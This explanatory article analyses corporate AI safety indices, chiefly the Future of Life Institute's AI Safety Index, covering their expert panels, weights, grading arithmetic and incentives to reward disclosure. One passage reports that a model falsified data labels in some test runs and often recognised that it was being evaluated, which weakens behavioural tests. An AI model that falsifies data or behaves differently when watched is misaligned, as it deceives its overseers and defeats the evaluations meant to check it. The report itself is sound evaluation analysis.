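# Corporate AI safety indices: why they rely on expert panels, and when their grades reward disclosure over safety

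## Why AI companies are graded by judges instead of measured

A safety index is a published comparison that gives AI companies grades or scores for their safety practices. Non-profit and academic groups publish the main ones. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risk. Its July 2026 edition covered nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the best overall grade was a C+. SaferAI, a risk-management research non-profit, scores safety frameworks, which are a company's published policies on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In one round of that work, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve companies scores between 8% and 34%. Stanford's Center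 for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores disclosure, meaning what a company makes public or tells a rater about its practices. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracks what the leading laboratories do to avert catastrophe.

It is less clear who reads these indices. Stelling and colleagues list regulators, investors, businesses that build products on the models, and campaigning organisations as possible users of the scores, but nobody has counted the actual users. The companies pay some attention, since five of the nine filled in the Future of Life Institute's 35-question survey for the 2026 edition. Regulators have a growing reason to pay attention too. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, which makes the quality of such documents a legal matter.

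### What stands in the way of measurement

People want to know a company's safety performance, which is how well it prevents harm, regardless of what it publishes. Risk managers in other industries express the level of a risk as some combination of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. For the worst harms from AI, there are no past events from which to estimate the likelihood. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and no AI company has caused an event of that size.

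The absence of a catastrophe so far is limited evidence that AI companies are safe. Nine companies over three years make 27 company-years. If each company ran a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe every year, which almost anyone would call intolerable, there would still be about a 6% chance (0.9^27) of seeing none. A record with no catastrophes also can't show which companies were careful and which were lucky. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that where data on rare and severe events are this sparse, analysts may have to rely on expert estimates, and that the limits of doing so for AI remain underexplored.

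Smaller harms do leave records, but incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent incidents that caught the public's attention. Many harms also appear only after another firm has built the model into a product, which makes it hard to assign blame.

Most of what a company does to prevent harm also happens out of public view. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of spending on security to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. This spending matters a great deal, but the index leaves it out because companies rarely disclose it. When a company publishes nothing on a subject, an outsider often cannot tell whether it has a poor practice or a good one that it keeps private.

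Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks that yield a comparable number for each model, only partly solve the problem because they test a model, whereas the index grades a company. A company can fail in ways that no test of its model would reveal, for instance when a manager overrules the safety staff. The index uses four sources of benchmarks in one of its six domains, and its publisher treats the results as a minimum. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests of dangerous capability show what a model can do, which is only one ingredient of risk. Small changes in the wording of a test can also shift its result, and a tester who allows fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have may underestimate the model.

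Recent models can also often tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, gives an example. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had three days to test a near-final version for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. In one setting, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% (36 of 100) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

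OpenAI has some evidence to the contrary. It re-ran 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's coding work with both models, and Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. When the company excluded every task in which either model voiced awareness of a test, the difference was about 57%, so the improvement does not seem to come from those cases. However, that filter catches only what a model writes down, and Anthropic describes the rates of test awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra had. An index based on behavioural tests would therefore partly reward skill at recognising tests.

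### Promises, processes and outcomes

Raters can't measure safety directly, so they have to look at things that are easier to observe, such as promises, processes and outcomes. Promises are a company's statements about what it will do, such as a safety framework or a signature on a voluntary code. Processes are what the company does, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release or paying outsiders who find flaws. Outcomes are the eventual effects on users and everyone else.

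Whistleblowing shows how much a company's promises, processes and outcomes can differ. A written policy that protects employees who report dangers is a promise, a working channel for the reports is a process, and the outcome is whether people speak up and keep their jobs. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written policy to be reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so a rater who read only the policy would have misjudged Meta.

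The index draws on all of these. Its domain on safety frameworks covers promises, its risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, and its current harms domain covers outcomes, though many of those are benchmark scores, which are proxies for harm rather than counts of it. The more relevant the evidence is, the less of it there is. Anyone can read a company's promises, but the company can rewrite them. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approach set danger thresholds. Outsiders can often learn that a process took place, but only sometimes whether the company did it well.

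### Four ways to arrive at a score

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to read evidence about each company and assign grades using their own judgement. The evidence is sorted into indicators, each covering a single company practice, but no indicator has a fixed weight in the total.

SaferAI's analysts work from a rubric, a set of written rules on what evidence earns which score. Stelling and colleagues used 65 written criteria, each with its own weight. For each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion, they published a score, the quotations behind it and their reasoning, so a reader who disputes a score can see exactly what it was based on. The drawback is that they scored only whether the document contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was.

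A yes/no checklist goes further in the same direction. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers only by counting how many items on its list they disclose.

In an independent assessment, outsiders see internal evidence and are free to publish what they find. Not all assessments called independent meet this standard. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope, and might have been able to block the publication of bad results.

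All of these methods depend on someone's judgement. Panel members exercise it as they read. A rubric's author exercises much of it beforehand, when choosing criteria and weights, and some later, when deciding whether a vague phrase in a framework deserves 10% or 25%. Someone also has to decide which questions a checklist asks and whether they all count equally, and an assessor inside the company has to decide what to demand to see.

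### The argument over discretion

There are good reasons to use expert panels. The evidence includes benchmark percentages, lawsuits, policy documents, newspaper investigations and survey answers, which share no common unit. Someone has to judge how much a strong testing programme makes up for a bad record on privacy, because there are no agreed weights. Ziosi and colleagues find the same gap in the companies' own frameworks, which mostly handle risks one at a time. It remains unsettled how to add the risk of an AI-assisted chemical attack to the risk of discrimination, or even whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

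Expert judges can also adapt quickly as the field changes. Four companies had published safety frameworks when Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric in 2024, and about a year later SaferAI had twelve to score. When new capabilities make a commitment obsolete, an expert can give it less weight without waiting for someone to revise a scoring sheet. It is also harder for companies to tailor what they publish to the grading criteria when those criteria aren't written down.

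An expert panel also gives an index authority. The Future of Life Institute's panel includes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the institute says it chose the panel's members so that the scores would rest on "authoritative judgements". Alaga and colleagues expect companies to respond to poor grades especially when the grades are public and people regard them as legitimate. The panel's authority is therefore a reason to expect the grades to have influence, but not a reason to expect them to be right.

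The first objection to discretionary grades is that outsiders cannot retrace how judges reached them. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of its reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a company with a C cannot work out which facts produced it. The institute concedes that its panelists' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights tends to make grading less consistent. Researchers study the size of this effect by measuring inter-rater agreement, which compares the scores that different judges give the same case when they work separately.

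A more serious problem is that using expert judgement doesn't give the judges any more facts. Much of the evidence is self-reported, meaning that the company supplies it and the rater does not check it. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Averaging several grades helps cancel errors that differ between judges, but not an error they all picked up from the same misleading document. Expert judgement is therefore a reasonable way to handle the lack of agreed weights, but it doesn't make up for the raters' lack of access.

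### A rubric for judges

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote a rubric to give judges some structure, without claiming that the resulting grades are measurements. It applies only to safety frameworks and has seven criteria in three groups, with 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete.

| Group | Criterion | What the grader asks | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
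| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework, if followed, keep risk acceptable? | Clear causal pathways; empirical evidence |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins; stress tests |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | In-house competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Staff incentives; monitoring |
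| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do the job? | Autonomy from product teams |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; stated rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; implementation audits |

Each criterion gets one of six grades, from A to F with E included. The grade depends on how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the effort matches the stakes. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal. A C means that the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and that the effort falls just short of what the stakes call for. An F means that almost every part needs work. The paper predicts that graders will have trouble telling the middle tiers apart. For example,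 "notable" areas for improvement earn a C, while "major" ones earn a D.

There are three proposed ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts (ideally more than 20) grade each criterion separately, and the organisers report the averages. This is the cheapest option but leaves little room for discussion. A Delphi study begins with the same survey, then shows participants the pooled grades and anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, brings them together in a workshop, and lets them revise their grades. Participants hear arguments they had not considered, but they may also defer to the most eminent person in the room. In an audit, the graders see confidential material, interview staff and perhaps watch safety tests, typically after signing non-disclosure agreements.

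Only the audit, of the three methods, changes the evidence graders use. The paper describes audits as particularly useful for four of the seven criteria: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A survey or a Delphi study can still produce a letter grade for compliance, but the graders will have based it largely on the company's own account of how it makes staff comply.

The rubric has no weights, and its authors advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would deserve no praise even if it got an A for everything else. For readers who want a total anyway, they suggest in a footnote that one could multiply the scores for the three groups, each with its own weight. Multiplication penalises a weak spot. With marks out of five, a company with 5, 1 and 5 gets 25, while one with 3, 3 and 3 gets 27 despite its lower average. But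 the weights don't affect the ranking, because multiplying a group's score by a constant scales every company's total by the same factor. To make one group count for more, its weight would have to be an exponent.

### Goodhart's law and the two-task problem

Companies can react to being rated, which the discussion so far has left out. Alaga and colleagues hope that they will react with a "race to the top". They also mention "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is.

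In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a central bank starts to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Before anyone graded AI companies' safety frameworks, a long and careful one was a fair sign that a company took safety seriously, because few other companies would have bothered to write it. Once raters award points for such frameworks, a company has a second reason to write one, so a framework is weaker evidence that the company takes safety seriously. Raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming, and a company can do it without making a single false statement.

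Goodhart's law is an unconditional warning. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom supplied some conditions in their 1991 paper on multitask principal-agent problems. They consider an employer whose worker has several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying for measured results draws time away from the other tasks. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect whatever the test leaves out. If the neglected task matters enough, and the worker would have given it some attention unprompted, the employer can do better with a flat wage than with a bonus. This result depends on the tasks competing for time. If progress on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

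A safety index rewards companies with reputation instead of wages, but the same structure applies. Suppose an invented company has ten units of effort and spends *d* on documentation, which the rater sees, and *s* on safety work, which the rater does not see. Its true safety is √*d* + 3√*s*. Documentation helps somewhat, since staff follow written procedures more reliably, and the same amount of safety work helps three times as much. Because of the square roots, each further unit of either adds less than the one before. Safety is highest with one unit of documentation and nine of safety work, where moving a little effort from one to the other would gain nothing. True safety is then √1 + 3√9 = 10.

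If a rater awards 3√*d* points for documentation and can see nothing else, the company gets its best score by putting all ten units into documents. It then scores 9.5, but its true safety is 3.2. A rival that put one unit into documents and the other nine into work the rater can't see would score 3 points while being three times as safe.

Suppose the rater starts checking safety work and adds *k*√*s* points for what it can confirm, where *k* increases with how much the rater sees. The company's best split then changes as follows.

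| Checking | Documentation | Safety work | Score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Light (*k* = 1) | 9 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Moderate (*k* = 3) | 5 | 5 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| Heavy (*k* = 9) | 1 | 9 | 30 | 10 |

Light checking nearly doubles true safety, largely because the square roots make the first unit of safety work the most valuable. If useful safety work came only in large lumps, a light check might achieve nothing. The split that maximizes the score also maximizes safety only in the last row, where the rater values the two activities in the same one-to-three ratio as the true formula. A real rater does not know that ratio. The rater also has to check the work itself, because a rater who relies on another document about the work is only rewarding more documentation.

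The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed budget of ten units. If a company had been splitting its effort evenly, its true safety would drop from 8.9 to 3.2 once the documents-only rating was introduced. But a company that had been doing nothing, and added ten units of effort because of the bad publicity, would rise from zero to 3.2.

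## The AI Safety Index: how its expert panel grades

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, the latest in July 2026. The institute's staff choose the companies, gather the evidence and arrange it in tables called grading sheets. Seven outside reviewers use these sheets to grade each company.

### Gathering the evidence

To choose companies for the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started with the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It looked for companies that had highly ranked models and were still investing in new ones, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it in for one more edition, bringing the total to nine companies.

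Staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. They read system cards, research papers, policy documents, testimony to governments and press reports. They preferred a company's own documents to second-hand accounts, and used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey, which has 35 questions according to the methodology chapter and 34 according to its own instructions. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing. The rest cover outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Companies may skip any question. The institute publishes all the answers and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey can only reveal facts that a company is willing to make public but hasn't yet.

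The grading sheets fill 85 pages. For each indicator, they give a definition, a reason for including it and an entry for every company, with 333 entries in all. Under biological and chemical risk, for example, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gives the company's conclusion, its reasoning, five kinds of test and the relevant pages of the system card. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read "Not mentioned". Much of the evidence reviewers read is therefore the staff's summary of a company's summary of its own tests. Reviewers can follow links to the originals, but they are volunteers with a great deal to read.

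### From letters to an overall grade

The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, the day evidence collection closed. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, on a scale from A+ to F, and could add comments. The institute uses the American grade-point system, in which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so the lowest passing grade, D-, is worth 0.7.

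A company's score in a domain is the plain average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the plain average of its six domain scores. The institute then converts the overall score back into a letter, and the published results show that it rounds down. OpenAI's 2.28 earned a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. xAI's 0.65 earned an F because a D- starts at 0.7.

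Three of the nine companies therefore missed a higher grade by 0.05 or less. In a domain with four reviewers, a single reviewer who raised OpenAI from C to B- would have added 0.7 ÷ 24, or about 0.03, to its overall score, enough for a C+. The results chapter lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in its text and a C in its table. The numerical scores are more informative than the letters, but the method isn't precise enough to justify their second decimal place.

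### Discretion inside the domains, fixed weights between them

The institute says it uses a panel because the index covers technical research, corporate governance and public policy, and few people are expert in all three. It sets no weights within a domain so that reviewers can emphasise whatever they consider most critical.

Chinese companies show why this freedom might help. American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies more often face draft laws and official standards that have not yet taken effect. The institute says it is not obvious which of these a company is more likely to honour. A rubric would have to settle that in advance for every case. Instead, the institute summarises the Chinese rules in its grading sheets, alongside the European Union's code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois, and lets reviewers decide how much they count.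 It tells them this material is context and does not set grading thresholds.

Reviewers can decide how much each indicator counts within a domain, but every domain counts for one sixth of the total. A reviewer who thinks plans for controlling superhuman AI matter more than everything else combined cannot reflect that in the grades. The methodology chapter contains no argument for equal weights. The table shows what each indicator would be worth if reviewers also weighted the indicators within each domain equally.

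| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Share of total per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests; rewards for finding flaws | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmarks; user privacy; military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk identification; risk governance | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Control strategy; monitoring of internal use | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; whistleblowing | 4.2% |
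| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions; signed commitments | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so with equal weights whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the total, while the indicator for dangerous-capability tests would make up 2.8%. A risk specialist would be very unlikely to choose that ratio deliberately. A reviewer can give whistleblowing less weight, but that weight then shifts to the remaining governance indicator, the company's legal structure, rather than to the tests.

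Because reviewers choose how to weigh the evidence, they can also treat companies differently on the same subject. The sheets describe every company's military work or alleged military ties, and xAI and Mistral openly pursue defence contracts. Yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Reviewers may have considered it for the other companies without saying so, but nobody outside the panel can tell.

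### What the scales ask for

Each domain has its own scale, with a one-line description of each letter grade. The institute calls these absolute standards because reviewers compare a company with the descriptions, not with its rivals. This is a sound choice, since grading on a curve would give the best company an A however bad the whole industry was. Under fixed standards, the public can see from a top grade of C+ that reviewers found even the best company lacking.

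But a one-line description gives graders little guidance. In risk assessment, a C means "partial" assessments with serious harms "mostly controlled", and a D means "fragmented" assessments with serious harms "poorly controlled". Alaga and colleagues expected graders to struggle with middle tiers like these even when using a much longer rubric.

Some of the lines also combine separate questions. An A in risk assessment requires both "state-of-the-art evaluations" and "no serious harm potential". A company could test its model very well and find that it is dangerous, and it's unclear from the scale what grade the company should then get. The state of the art advances each year, so the same tests could earn an A in one edition and a B in a later one. The institute may intend this, but it makes the standard less absolute than the name suggests.

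### How far one reviewer can move a grade

Reviewers grade only the domains they know, so each domain has at most seven graders. The methodology chapter doesn't give the number for each domain. One unusual opinion counts for more in a smaller group, as these invented grades for one company in one domain show.

| Reviewers | Grades | Average | Domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three who broadly agree | B, B-, B- | 2.80 | B- |
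| The same three and a severe fourth | B, B-, B-, D | 2.35 | C+ |
| Three, one of them severe | B, B-, D | 2.23 | C |
| Seven, one of them severe | B, B, B-, B-, B-, B-, D | 2.54 | C+ |

The severe fourth reviewer lowers the company's domain score by 0.45 and its overall score by 0.075. A reviewer who was that hard on one company in all six domains would lower its overall score by 0.45, more than the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

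The institute could use the median, the middle grade in ranked order, which is a B- in every row of the table. The median would limit the effect of a single harsh reviewer, but it would also discount a reviewer who noticed a real danger the others missed. With so few reviewers, it is hard to tell those two cases apart without reading the reasons for their grades.

A strict reviewer who marks every company down by the same amount doesn't change their order within a domain, except at the bottom, where a company with an F can't fall any further. Strictness is more likely to distort comparisons between domains. The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest domain, and the reviewers' comments give substantial reasons for that view. But if the stricter reviewers happened to grade that domain and the more lenient ones graded information sharing, some of the gap between the two would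 come from the difference in reviewers.

### Traces of disagreement

The institute publishes no measure of agreement among reviewers and no range of grades for any company. The closest it comes is a remark that reviewers "diverged" on governance at the lower-ranked companies. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

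The published scores imply that at least one reviewer gave Mistral a passing grade in a domain where its published grade is an F. Mistral's overall score is 0.33, so its six domain scores must add up to about 1.98. Its only passing domain grade, a D- in information sharing, is worth less than 1.0. The other five domain scores must therefore add up to at least 0.95, even after allowing for rounding, but they would add up to zero if every reviewer had failed Mistral in all five.

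A domain with an F has a score below 0.7, so at least two of the five must be above zero to reach 0.95. A score between zero and 0.7 is possible only if at least one reviewer gave an F and at least one gave a passing grade. The same arithmetic shows at least two such split domains each for DeepSeek and Z.ai, and at least one for xAI. In total, reviewers disagreed in at least seven cases about whether a company had passed a domain. These scores don't show how far apart the reviewers were, which could be as close as an F and a D- or as far as an F and a B.

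The Future of Life Institute printed numerical domain scores in the Summer 2025 edition. xAI and DeepSeek both scored exactly 0 in risk assessment, so every reviewer who graded them gave an F. The 2026 edition has only letter grades for the domains, so readers can't tell whether an F there was unanimous.

Keeping individual grades confidential may make reviewers franker, because no company can trace a bad grade to the person who gave it. The reviewers work in the same small field as the companies, which hire its graduates and fund some of its research. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without naming anyone. Outsiders could then see whether a C meant that everyone thought the company mediocre or that half the panel rated it highly. They could also check the arithmetic, which would be useful because the report contains small slips.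 For example, it lists as a key finding that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, but the best grade in its table is a D+.

### Independence

The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The 2026 panel consists of six academics and Sneha Revanur, who founded and leads Encode, a youth-led organisation that advocates AI regulation. According to the institute's two-page summary, all seven volunteered.

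The methodology chapter doesn't define a conflict of interest or include declarations from the reviewers. One reviewer's biography mentions regularly advising industry leaders, and a reader can't tell whether the institute considers that a conflict. In its own survey, the institute asks companies to describe the financial, governance and commercial ties of every outside group that tested their models. It could reasonably ask its panel for the same.

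A strict ban on conflicts of interest would also have a drawback, because it would exclude a company's employees and contractors, who know the most about its safety work. The panel would be more independent of the companies, but it would rely more on the grading sheets, which the institute writes.

The institute takes sides on AI policy. Its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large models drew 30,000 signatories, Time reported. In the press release for the 2026 index, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" (quoted in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

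The same organisation selects the companies, indicators and reviewers, writes the scales, and compiles the evidence. Its staff also rated each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, and the reviewers saw those ratings before grading governance.

The institute's policy views are easiest to see in the information-sharing domain. One indicator records whether a company's leaders or staff have endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it is safe. This position is close to what the institute itself campaigns for. The domain's grading scale also reserves an A for companies that publicly support stronger safety standards, including in legislation. Read literally, this means a company that disclosed everything but opposed every AI bill could not get an A for sharing information.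 Lobbying against safety rules may well be relevant to a company's safety, but it is separate from disclosure, and informed people disagree about which bills would help.

In the Future of Life Institute's defence, outsiders assign every grade, and the sheets they work from are public. The institute says its staff used the same search protocols and standards of evidence for every company. It prints the survey answers in full and invites corrections. Because companies can point out false entries, the institute, a campaigning organisation, has a strong reason to get its facts right. Publication helps less against biased selection, because readers can check what is on a sheet more easily than they can notice what staff left out.

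The reviewers may also tend to grade low as a group. David Krueger, a panel member, calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published beside the grades. A panel with more optimistic members would probably have graded higher. That isn't evidence of bias, since people who study a danger may worry about it because of what they know. But the order of the companies deserves more confidence than the letter grades, because a shared tendency to grade low affects all of them.

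### The limits the institute states

The most serious limit is that the institute has to take companies' reports on trust. For example, its staff scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items and gave Google DeepMind's an average of 5.6 out of 10, slightly above the 5.4 they gave OpenAI's. OpenAI has published its policy, but Google DeepMind only described its own in a survey, so staff could not read it.

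The institute also says that relying on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture, meaning how seriously people inside a company treat danger from day to day. It expects to understate present harm too, because benchmarks and documented incidents capture little of the concentration of power, users' loss of independent thought or effects on education. One reviewer called the current harms domain "not a fully representative assessment".

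The Summer 2025 edition also acknowledged that the index's method was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards self-governance and openness, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 limitations section omits this point. The Future of Life Institute has since added the summaries of Chinese regulation, which help reviewers interpret a document's absence, but the indicators still reward companies for publishing documents.

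### Four editions

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), already had seven reviewers, six domains and the same grade-point system. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference website, it had 42 indicators.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | First edition |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | Shorter survey, focused on whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use |
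| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | New indicators for signed codes and statements; summaries of Chinese rules |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | New indicators for safety incidents and military use; American state laws; questions on testers' independence |

For the second edition, the institute said it chose indicators that revealed real differences between companies, favoured action over promises, had enough public evidence, allowed consistent evaluation and rewarded leadership. Requiring public evidence is sensible, but it steers the index towards what companies disclose. By the next edition, the institute had dropped two outside tests of how well models resist attack and added three indicators that record signatures or endorsements. Signatures and endorsements are easy to verify, but they are promises more than actions.

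The institute has also changed who scores the safety frameworks domain. In Summer 2025 it used SaferAI's assessment of the companies' frameworks. In 2026 it used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own reviewers did the scoring.

Even moving an indicator to another domain can change its weight. In Summer 2025, lobbying was one of five governance indicators, worth 3.3% of the total with equal weights. It is now one of ten in information sharing, worth 1.7%. The move also raised the combined share of the three whistleblowing indicators from 10% to 12.5%, although they had not changed.

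The institute says that keeping the indicators largely stable lets it track each company over time, and 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from Winter 2025. The panel has changed more. Three of the first seven graders listed by the Future of Life Institute, Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Jessica Newman, have left, as has Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who joined for the second edition. In the invented example above, replacing the severe fourth reviewer with a typical one would raise the domain grade from C+ to B- without any change at the company. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026, but that edition also had a new reviewer, Robert Trager, and two new indicators, so the published grades don't show how much of the fall was due to changes at the company.

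## The AI Safety Index: what raises and lowers a grade

In the Future of Life Institute's table of grades for the Summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first and Mistral, a French company new to the index, came last.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
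| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

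Six of the nine companies earned their highest grade, or tied for it, in information sharing. This is also the domain where companies get credit for signatures and completed questionnaires, which is a reason to check how much the ranking depends on it.

### What the indicators give credit for

The table below sorts the 37 indicators by what a company has to do to satisfy their definitions. "Publishing" covers indicators that a document or public statement could satisfy. "Taking part" means filling in someone else's questionnaire. "Doing" covers work and business decisions, while "outcomes" covers how models behaved in tests and what happened to users and staff. The shares assume that all indicators within a domain have equal weight.

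| What earns credit | Indicators | Share of total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | 12 | 38.6% | Safety frameworks; whistleblowing policy; system prompts |
| Signing | 3 | 5.0% | EU code of practice; Seoul safety commitments |
| Taking part | 2 | 3.3% | G7 questionnaire; the institute's own survey |
| Doing | 14 | 39.6% | Dangerous-capability tests; watermarking; lobbying |
| Outcomes | 6 | 13.4% | Four benchmarks; safety incidents; treatment of whistleblowers |

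Some of these placements are debatable. Technical safety research is listed under "doing", although the institute counts only research that a company publishes. Counting it as publishing instead would raise the combined share of publishing, signing and taking part from 46.9% to 51.1%. Reviewers also learn about much of what is listed under "doing" from documents.

With equal weights, going from zero to full marks on one of *n* indicators in a domain adds 4/*n* to the domain score and 4/(6*n*) to the overall score. The overall gain is 0.17 in governance, 0.11 in risk assessment and 0.07 in information sharing. Publishing a whistleblowing policy could therefore raise a company's overall score more than running a human uplift trial, even though the trial takes far more work. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that tests whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm.

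Answering the institute's survey would add 0.07 to a company's grade. xAI had answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, and it finished 0.05 short of a passing grade. The two amounts are similar, but reviewers don't add up marks this mechanically, so nobody can say that xAI failed because it didn't answer the survey.

Besides the survey, another of the institute's own projects earns companies credit, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The grading sheets describe it as an open letter from a broad coalition, and their definition doesn't name an organiser, but the Future of Life Institute said in its Winter 2025 report that it had issued the statement itself. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators therefore reward companies for cooperating with the organisation that rates them.

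Credit for answering the survey is easier to defend, because the answers give reviewers facts they would not otherwise have. But those facts can already improve a company's grades in governance and risk assessment, so a company that answers may benefit twice. A signature on the statement shows a company's policy position but very little about how it operates.

Few companies could have gained much from the statement. The sheets list six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them corporate leaders. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but the company still got a D for information sharing.

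Signatures and participation alone don't seem to decide grades in that domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a D, though Z.ai can claim credit on three of the five indicators for signing and taking part, counting its chief executive's signature, and Alibaba Cloud on none. Mistral can claim credit on two and has a D-.

Google DeepMind got a B- even though it publishes neither its system prompts (the standing instructions given to a deployed model) nor a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Reviewers also called it "largely uncooperative on policy", although a B on the grading scale is meant for companies that publicly support most safety initiatives. xAI does publish system prompts and got a D. Google DeepMind signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, filled in the G7 questionnaire and answered the survey, which probably helped its grade. Its leaders' frequent public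 discussion of extreme risks may have helped too.

### Recalculating the ranking

Converting the rounded-down domain letters back into numbers gives overall scores that are too low, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. The rebuilt scores therefore give only a rough estimate of how leaving out information sharing changes the overall scores.

| Company | Published score | Rebuilt from letters | Rebuilt without information sharing | Place on current harms alone |
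|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | Joint 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | Joint 2nd |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | Joint 6th |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 | Joint 4th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Joint 4th |
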